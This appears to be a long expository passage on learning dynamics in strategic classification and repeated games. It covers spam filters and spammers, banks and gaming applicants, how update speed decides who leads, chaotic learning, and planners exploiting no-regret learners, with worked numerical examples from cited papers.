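In one of their simulations, a model divides its weight between two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. At their learning rate of 0.05, their formula implies that a weight near 0.7 returns to that value if the combined influence is below about 8.5. With an influence of 14, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves in turn to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. It never settles, and the model's loss also fluctuates chaotically.

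The platforms' combined influence can be large because one platform dominates or because there are many small ones. So even a platform that updates cautiously can end up in a chaotic market once enough others join.

### When banks and applicants both adapt

In these models, people always respond to a given deployed model in the same way. But real applicants learn gradually what works, and several banks may compete for them. Couto and colleagues model this with *replicator equations*, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average in its population and declines when it earns less.

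Banks can be moderate or strict. Half of the applicants are sound, and they either leave their application alone or pay 5 to strengthen it. Unsound applicants either fake a better application for 1 or actually improve for 5. The other payoffs are as before, with a loan worth 50 to any applicant.

At first, moderate banks cannot detect faking, and strict banks accept only sound applicants who have strengthened their applications. From all 8,000 starting mixtures that Couto and colleagues tried, strict banks took over and every unsound applicant faked. The banks' decisions were then perfectly accurate, but every sound applicant had to pay to strengthen their application.

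If moderate banks can detect faking, 96% of starting mixtures lead to a much better result, in which moderate banks take over, sound applicants face no extra burden, and unsound applicants improve.

Perfect detection is a lot to ask, so Couto and colleagues also tried *recourse*, in which strict banks tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who really improve. From an even mixture of strategies, all unsound applicants end up improving, but about 65% of banks are strict and sound applicants still pay. From some other starting points, the populations cycle:

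- When nearly all banks are moderate, faking pays better than improving, so it spreads.
- Losses on fakers then give strict banks an advantage.
- As strict banks become more common, unsound applicants go back to improving.
- Strict banks then lose out, because they turn away sound applicants who have not strengthened their applications.

At the centre of this cycle, 92% of banks are moderate and 20% of unsound applicants fake. A faker there earns 0.92 × 50 − 1 = 45 on average, the same as the 50 − 5 = 45 earned by someone who improves. The cycle is better for most people than the original outcome, since sound applicants pay nothing extra and most unsound ones improve.

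Couto and colleagues also find that faster retraining can favour gaming. Banks again cannot detect faking, but now 85% of applicants are sound and a repaid loan earns the bank 20 instead of 10. Besides the strict outcome, the model now has a stable outcome in which banks are moderate, sound applicants pay nothing extra, and all unsound applicants fake. When banks adapt at the same speed as applicants, 30% of starting mixtures lead to this faking outcome, compared with 52% when banks adapt five times as fast.

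The equations suggest a reason. Sound applicants keep switching to stronger applications until 90% of banks are moderate. Moderate banks profit from accepting those who have not yet switched, whom strict banks reject. If banks adapt quickly, the moderate share is more likely to reach 90% before too many applicants have switched. Sound applicants then no longer need to strengthen their applications, and faking remains profitable. Banks earn 9.5 per applicant in this outcome, compared with 17 in the strict one, but each sound applicant saves 5.

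These percentages describe a grid of starting mixtures, not the chances in a real market. The speed of adaptation changes how often the populations reach each stable outcome, but not which outcomes are stable. Zrnic and colleagues view fast updating more favourably in a model with a single platform.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, remove the conflict of interest by assuming that all users want accurate predictions. Groups that get more accurate predictions than average grow, other groups shrink, and a single platform retrains on the current population. If the platform always finds the most accurate model available, the only stable outcomes have a single surviving group. When a group grows slightly, the retrained model fits it better, which attracts more of its members and improves the fit further. A mixed population can be in equilibrium, but any small disturbance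 upsets it. Overall accuracy rises as the population changes, partly because the people whom the model served badly leave.

Imperfect training can keep groups together. Saig and Rosenfeld trained an image classifier for two groups, one of ordinary pictures and the other of their mirror images. An even mixture gave 93.5% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for either group alone, but it was unstable. A platform can stabilise such a mixture by giving the shrinking group more weight than its share. If the target is 50% and a group has grown to 60%, the platform trains as though that group made up 40%.

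In another test, on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, the network memorised its training data, and the only equilibrium was a stable mixture. These tests used real pictures and digits, but equations determined how the groups grew and shrank.

So aligned interests do not guarantee that a platform will keep serving everyone. They do prevent the kind of chase seen in Couto and colleagues' model, where unsound applicants profit from the bank's mistakes and the bank tries to stop them.

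### Cycles with steady averages

When both sides of the spam game use fictitious play, and so respond to each other's past frequencies, the filter inspects text if more than a third of past messages had their spam in the text. The spammer uses the text if the filter has inspected it less than two-thirds of the time. Suppose that both start with the text, and that each repeats its last move in a tie. From round 20, the game goes like this:

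| Rounds | Filter inspects | Spam is in | Text inspections so far | Spam in text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | text | links | 85% | 33% |
| 41–52 | links | links | 65% | 25% |
| 53–59 | links | text | 58% | 34% |
| 60–76 | text | text | 67% | 49% |
| 77–112 | text | links | 78% | 33% |
| 113–131 | links | links | 66% | 28% |
| 132–142 | links | text | 61% | 34% |
| 143–166 | text | text | 67% | 43% |

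The last two columns slowly approach the equilibrium values of 67% and 33%, but neither side ever randomises. The two sides go through the same four combinations as in the simple cycle of best responses, and each pass takes longer because there is more history to outweigh. Someone who looked only at the averages might think the filter was mixing its inspections well, when it had just inspected text 53 times in a row. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that in games that are not zero-sum, even the averages may fail to settle.

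Learners that change their probabilities smoothly can cycle too. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". The learner favours the actions that would have earned most so far, but a penalty keeps it from putting all its weight on one action too soon. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight. Its average regret falls to zero whatever the opponent does.

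If both sides have almost no regret in a zero-sum game, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium. Let v be the spammer's average gain per message. Because the spammer has almost no regret, no fixed hiding place would have earned much more than v against the filter's average behaviour. Because the filter has almost no regret, no fixed inspection would have held the spammer's gain much below v. Each side's average strategy is therefore nearly a best response to the other's.

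The strategies themselves can keep moving. In the spam game, let p be the probability that the filter inspects text and q the probability that the spam is in the text. Under one common rule in this family, the product p²(1 − p) × q(1 − q)² never changes. Its maximum, about 0.0219, is at the equilibrium. If both sides start at p = q = 1/2, the product stays at 0.0156, so they can never reach the equilibrium. They circle it, and the filter's probability of inspecting text swings between about 43% and 86%.

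Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost any starting point. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and may cycle among the rest. They are sure to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising. The proof assumes that learning is continuous, which is a simplification for a platform that retrains once a week.

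A designer who controls both sides can damp such cycles. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, test each new strategy against current opponents and a reference opponent that they replace only occasionally. With this method, a measure of distance from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors fell from 0.088 to 0.0005. In a version with 1,000 actions, the method made little difference (0.0114 and 0.0108). A platform could test its filter against old spam as well as new, but it cannot make spammers train in the same way.

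### Chaos and the failure to reach equilibrium

Learning can also be chaotic in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players who learn the game by repeating what has worked. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. When ties are worth nothing, the players' strategies move in regular patterns. When one player gains 0.25 from each tie and the other loses 0.25, three of the five starting points listed in the paper lead to chaos. Four do when the amount is 0.5.

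Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that it is generally impossible to tell in advance whether play will be regular or chaotic. Each player's long-run average payoff is the same as in equilibrium, but payoffs vary more from round to round, so a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium.

Chaos seems to become more common as learners get faster or more numerous. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, two groups of agents learn at different rates. They settle when both rates are low, but raising both makes the system unstable or chaotic. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) study games with random payoffs and many possible actions. They find that the range of settings in which learning reaches a fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.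 Real contests do not have random payoffs, so this result is better evidence about typical games than about any particular platform.

A better learning rule would not solve the problem in every game. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic rule can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs. This restriction is realistic for a platform that does not know what spam is worth to a spammer.

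*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) cites a broader result from *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023). They prove that in some games, no deterministic rule for updating players' strategies based on their current ones reaches equilibrium from every starting point, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but these results mean we can't assume that players who keep adapting will reach one.

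### Forecasting when both update rules are known

Knowing both sides' update rules is sometimes enough to forecast their moves perfectly. In the fictitious play example, anyone with a tally of past moves can work out every later move, as long as both sides keep to their rules.

In a chaotic game, small errors in the starting point grow exponentially. In the most chaotic case that Sato and colleagues report, the growth rate is 0.0616 per unit of time, so an error becomes ten times as large about every 37 units. If a forecaster knows the players' probabilities to within 0.01, the error reaches 0.1 after about 37 units. Knowing them to within 0.001 only doubles that time, to about 75 units.

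The forecaster needs a lot of data for that extra accuracy if it has to estimate the opponent's probabilities from observed moves. Estimating a probability near one-third with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,200 observations, and a standard error of 0.001 takes about 220,000. The opponent's strategy will also have changed while the forecaster was collecting them. Having to infer the learning rule as well makes the problem even harder. Sato and colleagues note that the amount of data needed becomes enormous once the system has more than about five dimensions, and their rock-paper-scissors game already has four.

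Short-term forecasts and forecasts of averages can still be useful. In Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game, a player could predict its average loss but not when the bad periods would come. Outside zero-sum games, long-run averages need not match the equilibrium.

Sato and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. They reason that an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit any regular pattern in a player's behaviour. In the fictitious play example, the spammer hides spam in the links for 19 rounds while the filter is inspecting links, and could have earned 4 per round by moving to the text. The conjecture is meant for the case where both players can extrapolate. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy, and in chaotic play, neither can forecast the other well enough to gain.

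## How the speed of updating decides who leads

A platform leads if it gives agents time to settle on a response to each model before deploying the next. Most work on strategic classification assumes that agents respond at once, so the platform leads. Zrnic and colleagues instead let both sides learn gradually and show that a platform can choose the order of play by choosing how often it updates.

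### Proactive and reactive platforms

A platform is called *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the agents and *reactive* if it updates faster. Suppose a spam filter stays in place for many months while spammers revise their messages every week. The spammers have time to find out what gets past the filter, so the platform leads and should choose the filter with their eventual response in mind.

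Now suppose the platform retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers still revise their messages once a week. By Monday evening the filter has adjusted to Monday morning's messages, and the spammers face the adjusted filter for the rest of the week. They should therefore choose messages by anticipating how the filter will adjust. The spammers now lead, even though the platform updates faster. A side leads when its choice stays in place long enough for the other side to respond.

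In the model, time consists of *epochs*. Each epoch begins with one update by the slower side, followed by a fixed number of updates by the faster side. Neither side knows the other's losses, so both have to learn from experience. What the agents have to learn depends on who is slower:

- With a proactive platform, the agents' average regret against the model in place must go to zero as the number of updates in the epoch grows.
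- With a reactive platform, the agents must do nearly as well, over many epochs, as the fixed behaviour that works best once the platform has reacted to it.

The second condition is harder for agents to meet. Agents who can see the current model can work out how a different behaviour would fare against it, but not which model the platform would deploy in response. To learn that, they have to try the behaviour and wait for the platform to update.

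The first convergence theorem covers the proactive platform, which must experiment because it does not know how agents will respond to a new model. It changes its model slightly in a random direction, deploys it, waits for the agents to settle and measures the loss. It then moves the model in the opposite direction, going further if the loss was high. Together, these moves tend to lower the loss. If the platform's loss after the agents respond is a convex function of the model, its average loss approaches the loss at the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads.

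This can take a long time. The guaranteed limit on average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs, and a platform whose agents need a month to settle gets only 12 epochs a year. A platform that updates slowly but simply refits its model to the latest data, such as once a year, reaches at best a stable model, which may not be the optimal one.

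The second theorem covers the reactive platform, which needs only ordinary retraining, while the agents now have to do the experimenting. Each time the agents change their behaviour, the platform refits its model until the model settles. If the agents meet the harder condition and their updates depend smoothly on what they have seen, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents lead.

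### A regression in which both sides prefer the agents to lead

Zrnic and colleagues work out who gains from each order of play when the platform uses linear regression. In the simplest version, the platform predicts an outcome from one feature whose true coefficient is 1. (The figures below also hold for several features if the vector of true coefficients has length 1.) The agents want high predictions, and they can all shift their feature by the same amount m, up to a budget of 2, without changing the outcome.

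If the platform uses coefficient θ, the agents gain mθ. The platform's loss is half the average squared error, which equals ½(1 − θ)² + ½m²θ² plus a term for unavoidable noise. The first term is the loss from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the loss from being misled by the shift.

If the platform leads, any positive coefficient makes the agents use their whole budget, so m = 2. The platform's excess loss is then ½(1 − θ)² + 2θ². This is lowest at θ = 0.2, where it equals 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40. The agents gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.40.

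If the agents lead, the platform responds to a shift of m by setting its coefficient θ to 1/(1 + m²), so the agents gain m/(1 + m²). Their gain is highest at m = 1, which is half the largest shift they could make. The platform then sets θ = 0.5 and has an excess loss of 0.25, and the agents gain 0.50. Both sides do better than when the platform leads.

A large shift makes the feature so uninformative that the platform gives it almost no weight. When the agents shift less, the feature stays informative, the platform gives it more weight, and each unit of shifting benefits them more. Agents who follow have no reason to limit their shift, because the coefficient is already set and every extra unit benefits them. The platform cannot solve this by leading, because no positive coefficient would make them shift less. The coefficient it chooses, 0.2, is also its best response to a shift of 2, so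 the outcome when it leads is a Nash equilibrium.

The same formulas give the results for other budgets:

| Budget | Platform leads: excess loss | Platform leads: agents' gain | Agents lead: excess loss | Agents lead: agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With a budget of 1 or less, the agents use all of it whether they lead or follow, so the order of play makes no difference. With a budget of 10, a leading platform does almost as badly as if it ignored the feature, and the agents gain very little.

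Slow agents lead only if they learn how the platform reacts, because their restraint depends on looking ahead. At a coefficient of 0.5, a shift of 2 would earn them 1.0 instead of 0.5 until the platform retrained. The ordinary measure of regret holds the platform's models fixed, so by that measure they lose 0.5 every round. If they learned to eliminate that regret, they would move to a shift of 2, the platform would cut the coefficient to 0.2, and everyone would be back at 0.40.

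The platform also has to update much faster than the agents do. Suppose the agents alternate between shifts of 1 and 2, and the platform takes half the time between their updates to retrain. The agents then earn 0.525 on average, more than the 0.50 from holding steady, because they spend half of every second period exploiting a coefficient that the platform set for the smaller shift. Alternating earns them more than holding steady whenever retraining takes more than a third of the time between their updates.

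Another limitation is that the regression has no constant term. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a platform that could subtract a constant from every prediction would cancel the shift, regardless of who led.

The result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, is less open to this objection because only the people with a negative label shift their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when the agents lead, whatever the original data. As leaders, the agents can always choose the shift they would have made as followers, and the platform's best response to that shift is the model it would have led with. Any other shift benefits the platform, because the agents' best response to the model the platform would lead with is also the shift that hurts the platform most.

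### Simulations and the limits of the model

Zrnic and colleagues simulated this logistic regression with 100 data points over 50,000 epochs, with the faster side updating 200 times per epoch. When the budget was 2 and 10% or 50% of people had a positive label, both sides did clearly better with the agents leading. When 90% had a positive label, or the budget was 1, the two equilibria coincided. Even then, over a finite number of epochs, both sides generally did better with the agents leading.

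In a second set of simulations, the agents had no fixed budget but faced a penalty that grew with the square of their shift. Both sides again did better with the agents leading when the penalty was small, and the difference disappeared when it was large and most people had a positive label. These runs confirm that the learning methods reach the predicted equilibria, but the agents were algorithms whose step sizes the researchers chose.

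The biggest simplification is that all the agents act as one. In the regression, if everyone else shifts by 1, a single person among thousands who shifts by 2 gains 1.0 instead of 0.5 and hardly affects the coefficient. If everyone reasons this way, the average shift returns to 2 and the agents lose the benefit of leading. Agents can lead a fast platform if they coordinate, like ride-hailing drivers who log off together to push up fares, or if one of them is large enough to change the model alone.

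A single summary of the agents' behaviour, such as an average, can also hide what happens within the population. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (2023) models the whole distribution of the agents' features. In its simulations of a classifier and a population with competing aims, the population split into separate clusters before reaching its final distribution. That distribution was the same whichever side updated faster, but the population shifted more along the way when the classifier updated slowly.

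The platform must also know how fast the agents adapt. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that large companies can estimate this with the systems they already use to detect changes in their data. But one estimate may not fit all agents. A lender that retrains monthly could be slower than a fraudster with 30 SIM cards and faster than ordinary borrowers, so it would lead the fraudster and follow the borrowers.

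### When the slower side follows

The slower side does not always lead. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) simulated two learners in a game where both want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If both choose A, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.1. If both choose B, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything. One learner's algorithm learned about half as fast as the other's.

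The faster learner earned 0.70 per round on average and the slower one 0.36. Both began by choosing at random. The faster one soon settled on its favourite option, while the slower one was still experimenting and found that it did best by going along with that choice. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the algorithms to learn at about the same speed, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55.

They point out that this would not have happened if both learners had started strongly committed to their favourites. A slow learner with no settled behaviour cannot lead, because the other side has nothing to respond to. Competition among platforms can matter too. Couto and colleagues find the contrary, that faster retraining can favour gaming, and suggest the difference may arise because their model has many banks instead of one.

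### Users who steer a recommender

Recommender systems retrain on so much data that they may update slowly enough for their users to lead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who commit to a way of responding to recommendations, and a recommender that knows how each type of user behaves and maximises the time they spend on the platform. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener decides deliberately whether to start playing something, but how long they keep listening depends on impulse. The singer's songs keep the listener on the platform longer, so the recommender favours them.

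The listener can refuse the singer's songs to show that they want something else. If enough users share this taste, the prospect of refusals is enough to make the recommender start with calm music. Otherwise the listener has to give something up first. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to them and the singer 8. By refusing the singer once, the listener loses 8, then gains 2 on each later recommendation. This is worthwhile only if they look more than five recommendations ahead. In general, this horizon must exceed the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed ten.

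Users with shorter horizons accept whatever benefits the recommender most, even though they formally lead. As in the regression, moving first helps only those who take the other side's reaction into account. But here the two sides' interests conflict more, since the recommender does better if it keeps playing the singer.

A platform can make steering easier by letting users send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Suppose that the click takes 1 unit of effort and that the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does. In Shirali's formula, the required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can now signal disinterest without refusing the singer every time. The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which is a strong assumption about people who act partly on impulse.

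### Firms that choose their own pace

Online pricing offers field evidence on the speed of updating, though it involves rival firms rather than a platform and its agents. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that market. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sundays. The fastest firms reacted quickly to price changes by slower ones. For the same products, the daily firm charged 10% more than the fastest firm, and the weekly firms charged about 30% more.

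Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the slower firm acts partly as a leader. It knows that the faster firm will respond to any price it sets, so it has less reason to cut its own. Both charge more than they would if they set prices at the same time, and the faster firm charges less and earns more than the slower one. If firms can choose their speed, each wants a different speed from its rival's, so speeds are unequal in equilibrium. But five retailers may differ in many other ways, so the price gaps alone are not enough to establish that speed caused them.

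In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), firms choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. Each algorithm gradually moves towards whichever price currently earns more. In the main example, two firms earn 8 each if both price high and lose 1 each if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Pricing low earns a firm 1 more than pricing high if its rival prices high, and 2 more if its rival prices low, so both algorithms eventually price low.

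A firm can do better by using an algorithm that lowers its price more slowly. When one firm lowers its price, the other gains more from doing the same, so the other's algorithm moves to low prices faster and the period of high prices ends sooner. If both start with a 90% chance of pricing high and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates, they settle on about 0.48. The move to low prices then takes about 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both had a rate of 1. More patient firms choose even slower algorithms.

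The opposite happens if a firm gains more by undercutting a high-price rival than a low-price one. In that case, a firm that speeds up slows its rival down, so both always want to be faster. No equilibrium exists unless there is a maximum speed, in which case both firms choose it.

Some of this applies to platforms and outside agents. In both settings, a side that rarely updates commits itself, and how often it should update depends on how the other side responds. The agents in the regression hold back for much the same reason as the firms, since pushing harder would provoke a reaction that cancels the gain.

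But unlike two retailers, who can both profit from high prices at their customers' expense, a spammer and a filter have no outcome that benefits both. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report from ongoing work that in zero-sum games each side always gains by learning faster, which leads to an arms race. The case for slow algorithms therefore probably does not extend to spam, though it might extend to lending, where both sides benefit from sound loans.

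Contests that are close to zero-sum can also lead each side to try to update more slowly than the other. In the version of the spam game where spam in the text carries a costly fraud, the platform loses about 4/3 per message if it leads. If the spammer leads, its best choice is to put just over a sixth of its spam in the text. That is enough to make the platform inspect text every time, so the rest gets through in the links, and the platform loses about 5/3. The spammer gains what the platform loses in each case, so both want to lead. Zrnic and colleagues note that both sides might then keep slowing down, perhaps until they stop interacting. A platform that retrains automatically every few hours lets the spammer lead, and in this game it loses about 1/3 more per message as a result.

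## Planning against an opponent that learns by a known rule

A platform that retrains automatically follows a rule, and an outsider who works out the rule can plan around it. The *planner* is the side that knows the other's learning rule, and the *learner* is the side that follows that rule without planning in return. Either a platform or an outsider can be the planner. A spammer can plan against a filter that updates by a standard method, and the owner of an advertising exchange can plan against advertisers whose software learns what to bid. A planner can get its Stackelberg value by committing to one strategy, so the useful comparison is between that value and what it can get by changing its strategy over time.

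### Regret and swap regret

Take the filter from the spam game, but let every catch be worth 1. Under *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning rule, the filter gives each option a weight and chooses it with a probability proportional to that weight. After each message, it raises the weight of the option that would have caught the spam. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an example in which the weight doubles each time. Applied to the filter, it looks like this:

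| Message | Spam is in | Weights before the message (text, links) | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text | 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | text | 2, 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | links | 4, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | links | 4, 2 | 1/3 |

The filter makes 1.7 catches on average. It would have made 2 by always inspecting the same place, so its regret is 0.3 over the four messages. In longer contests, the filter does better if it changes its weights more gently. For n rounds, k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, Hartline shows that a suitable learning rate keeps average regret below 2h√(ln k / n), whatever the opponent does. With two options and 10,000 messages, average regret is less than 0.017 catches per message.

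The filter has to randomise to get this guarantee. If it always inspected the place where most past spam had been, a spammer who knew the rule could put every message in the other place and never get caught.

Multiplicative weights is one of several common *mean-based* rules, under which the learner rarely uses an action whose total payoff so far is far below another's. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines this precisely for a game of T rounds. Whenever an action's total payoff is more than γT below another's, the learner chooses it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

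Ordinary regret compares the learner's results with those of a single action used throughout. *Swap regret* is the amount the learner would have gained from the best set of substitutions, where each action can have its own substitute. For example, a filter that can inspect text, links or the sender's address might have done better by inspecting links every time it chose text, and the sender's address every time it chose links. Swap regret can never be smaller than ordinary regret, since replacing every action with the same one is also a set of substitutions.

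### What a planner can count on

In the version of the spam game where spam in the text carries a costly fraud, the platform does best by committing to inspect text slightly more than two-thirds of the time. Deng and colleagues prove that this kind of commitment works against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action that another always matches or beats. The planner repeats the same mix in every round. The learner's regret grows whenever it doesn't choose its best response, so such rounds must become rare.

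Suppose the platform inspects text 70% of the time. The spammer then earns 1.2 per message in the text and 1.4 in the links. If the spammer uses multiplicative weights, Hartline's bound limits its total regret over a million messages to about 6,700. Each message in the text adds 0.2 to that regret, so the spammer can put only about 3% of its messages there. The platform loses at most about 1.45 per message, compared with 5/3 if both sides moved at once. If it inspected text closer to two-thirds of the time, the platform would lose less in the end, but the spammer would take longer to learn to avoid the text.

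Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which the planner cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run:

- The game is zero-sum, or the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner's average swap regret goes to zero.

The two-action case covers the filter in the fraud game, so a spammer who plans against the filter can average no more than 5/3, however it varies its hiding places. This is because ordinary regret already limits what the filter could gain by replacing text with links or links with text. Exchanging the two gains exactly the sum of those amounts, so a filter with almost no regret also has almost no swap regret.

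Even in a zero-sum game, the planner can gain from knowing the learner's rule. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that force the learner's total regret to within a constant factor of the theoretical maximum. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains that the planner gains while the learner is still abandoning bad actions, and also from the learner's delay in reacting to changes. With the usual learning rates, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds bring twice the total gain but half the gain per round.

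### Beating the Stackelberg value

A mean-based learner with three actions can lose much more. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, in which the planner chooses the row and the planner's payoff is listed first. The learner's payoff of 0.1 is fixed here for simplicity, but in their version it shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
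| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid, and the planner then loses 2. If the planner commits to a mix that plays Top less than half the time, the learner still prefers Mid. If it plays Top between 50% and about 91% of the time, the learner prefers Right, but the planner's losses on Top are at least as large as its gains on Bottom. Above 91%, the learner prefers Left and the planner earns nothing. The planner's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

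Now suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and that the planner plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always choose the action with the highest total score, where a score is what the action would have earned in all rounds so far. The scores develop as follows:

| After round | Left's score | Mid's score | Right's score | Learner's next action | Planner's total payoff |
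|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 775 | −225 | −225 | 0 | Right | 450 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | game over | 900 |

During the first half, Top gives Left a small lead and puts Mid far behind. When the planner switches to Bottom, the learner keeps playing Left for 50 rounds, until Left's lead is gone, and then moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its score is so low after 500 rounds of Top that it catches up only as the game ends. The planner earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. If the 0.1 were smaller, the planner's average would be closer to 1.

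The learner ends with a total payoff of 0. Its regret is zero because no single action played throughout would have earned more, and Mid and Right would each have earned 0. But if it had played Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round.

A learner that uses multiplicative weights switches actions more gradually. If each point multiplies an action's weight by 1.1, the planner earns about 720 instead of 900, mostly because the learner takes longer to settle on Left.

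Deng and colleagues treat the learner's scores as a position that the planner can move. Only the differences between scores matter, so Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right are enough to describe the position in this example. The planner moves it from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then to (0, −450), then to (−450, 0). Each of the planner's actions moves the position in a fixed direction, and the region the position is in determines what the learner does. Planning against a mean-based learner therefore means finding the most profitable path.

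Deng and colleagues could not say how to find the best path in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, even if the planner knows the learner's rule exactly. The result covers a broad class of mean-based rules, including multiplicative weights. In zero-sum games, however, the planner can come close to the best plan by responding each round to the learner's current probabilities. The hardness result also does little to protect a learner in a small game like the one above, where a plan with a single switch is enough.

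Old scores caused the trouble, but training only on recent data does not in general prevent it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learner that takes small steps towards whichever action currently has the highest payoff. This learner has low regret over every stretch of the game. In a game with three actions for each side, the planner's Stackelberg value is 1/3, but it can earn 1/2 per round against this learner by switching actions each time the learner has moved entirely to one action.

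### Selling to a bidder that learns

The theory began with auctions, where the platform is the planner. Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg (2018) studied a seller who faces the same buyer repeatedly. The buyer's value for the item varies from round to round, and the buyer chooses bids with a no-regret algorithm.

Suppose the item is worth either 1 or 2 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller cannot see which. At a price of 1 the item always sells, and at a price of 2 it sells half the time, so either price earns the seller an average of 1 per round. This is the seller's Stackelberg value, the most that any fixed set of rules can earn. Braverman and colleagues prove that if the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, a seller who changes the auction over time can collect almost all of the item's average value of 1.5, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. They also show that other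 no-regret algorithms limit the seller to its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues extend these results from auctions to games in general.

Many real bidders are probably learners of some kind. Hartline reports that bids in online advertising auctions often cycle instead of settling at an equilibrium, and generally look like the output of algorithms. But these papers prove what a seller could do to such bidders, and do not measure whether any advertising platform does it.

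Real advertisers also have budgets, so they must decide whether to spend now or save without knowing if later rounds will be better. As a result, no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every possible opponent. Still, Fikioris and colleagues construct an algorithm that limits any planner to a budgeted version of its Stackelberg value, plus an amount per round that shrinks to zero. The learner forecasts its payoffs and costs and responds to the forecast, and the algorithm keeps correcting the forecasts so that a planner cannot exploit their errors.

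Some simpler methods also resist manipulation. Many advertisers use software that raises their bids when they are underspending their budget and lowers them when they are overspending. Fikioris and colleagues had already shown that the simplest version of this method resists manipulation in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, under a mild assumption about how much the advertisers value the items. The losses in Braverman and colleagues' model therefore don't show what a typical advertiser loses.

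### Why learning without swap regret is a defence

In the planner's game above, the learner plays Left in 550 rounds, and the planner plays Top in 500 of them, or 91%. Left is a best response to that mix. But in the 450 rounds when the learner plays Right, the planner always plays Bottom, and Right is not a best response to Bottom.

A learner with almost no swap regret cannot keep making this mistake. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, then in every group large enough to matter, that action must be close to a best response to the planner's mix in the group. The planner could have committed to that mix from the start, so it earns at most about its Stackelberg value in the group. Its overall payoff is an average over the groups, so it is also at most about that value. Deng and colleagues use this argument to prove that a planner gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy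 over time against such a learner.

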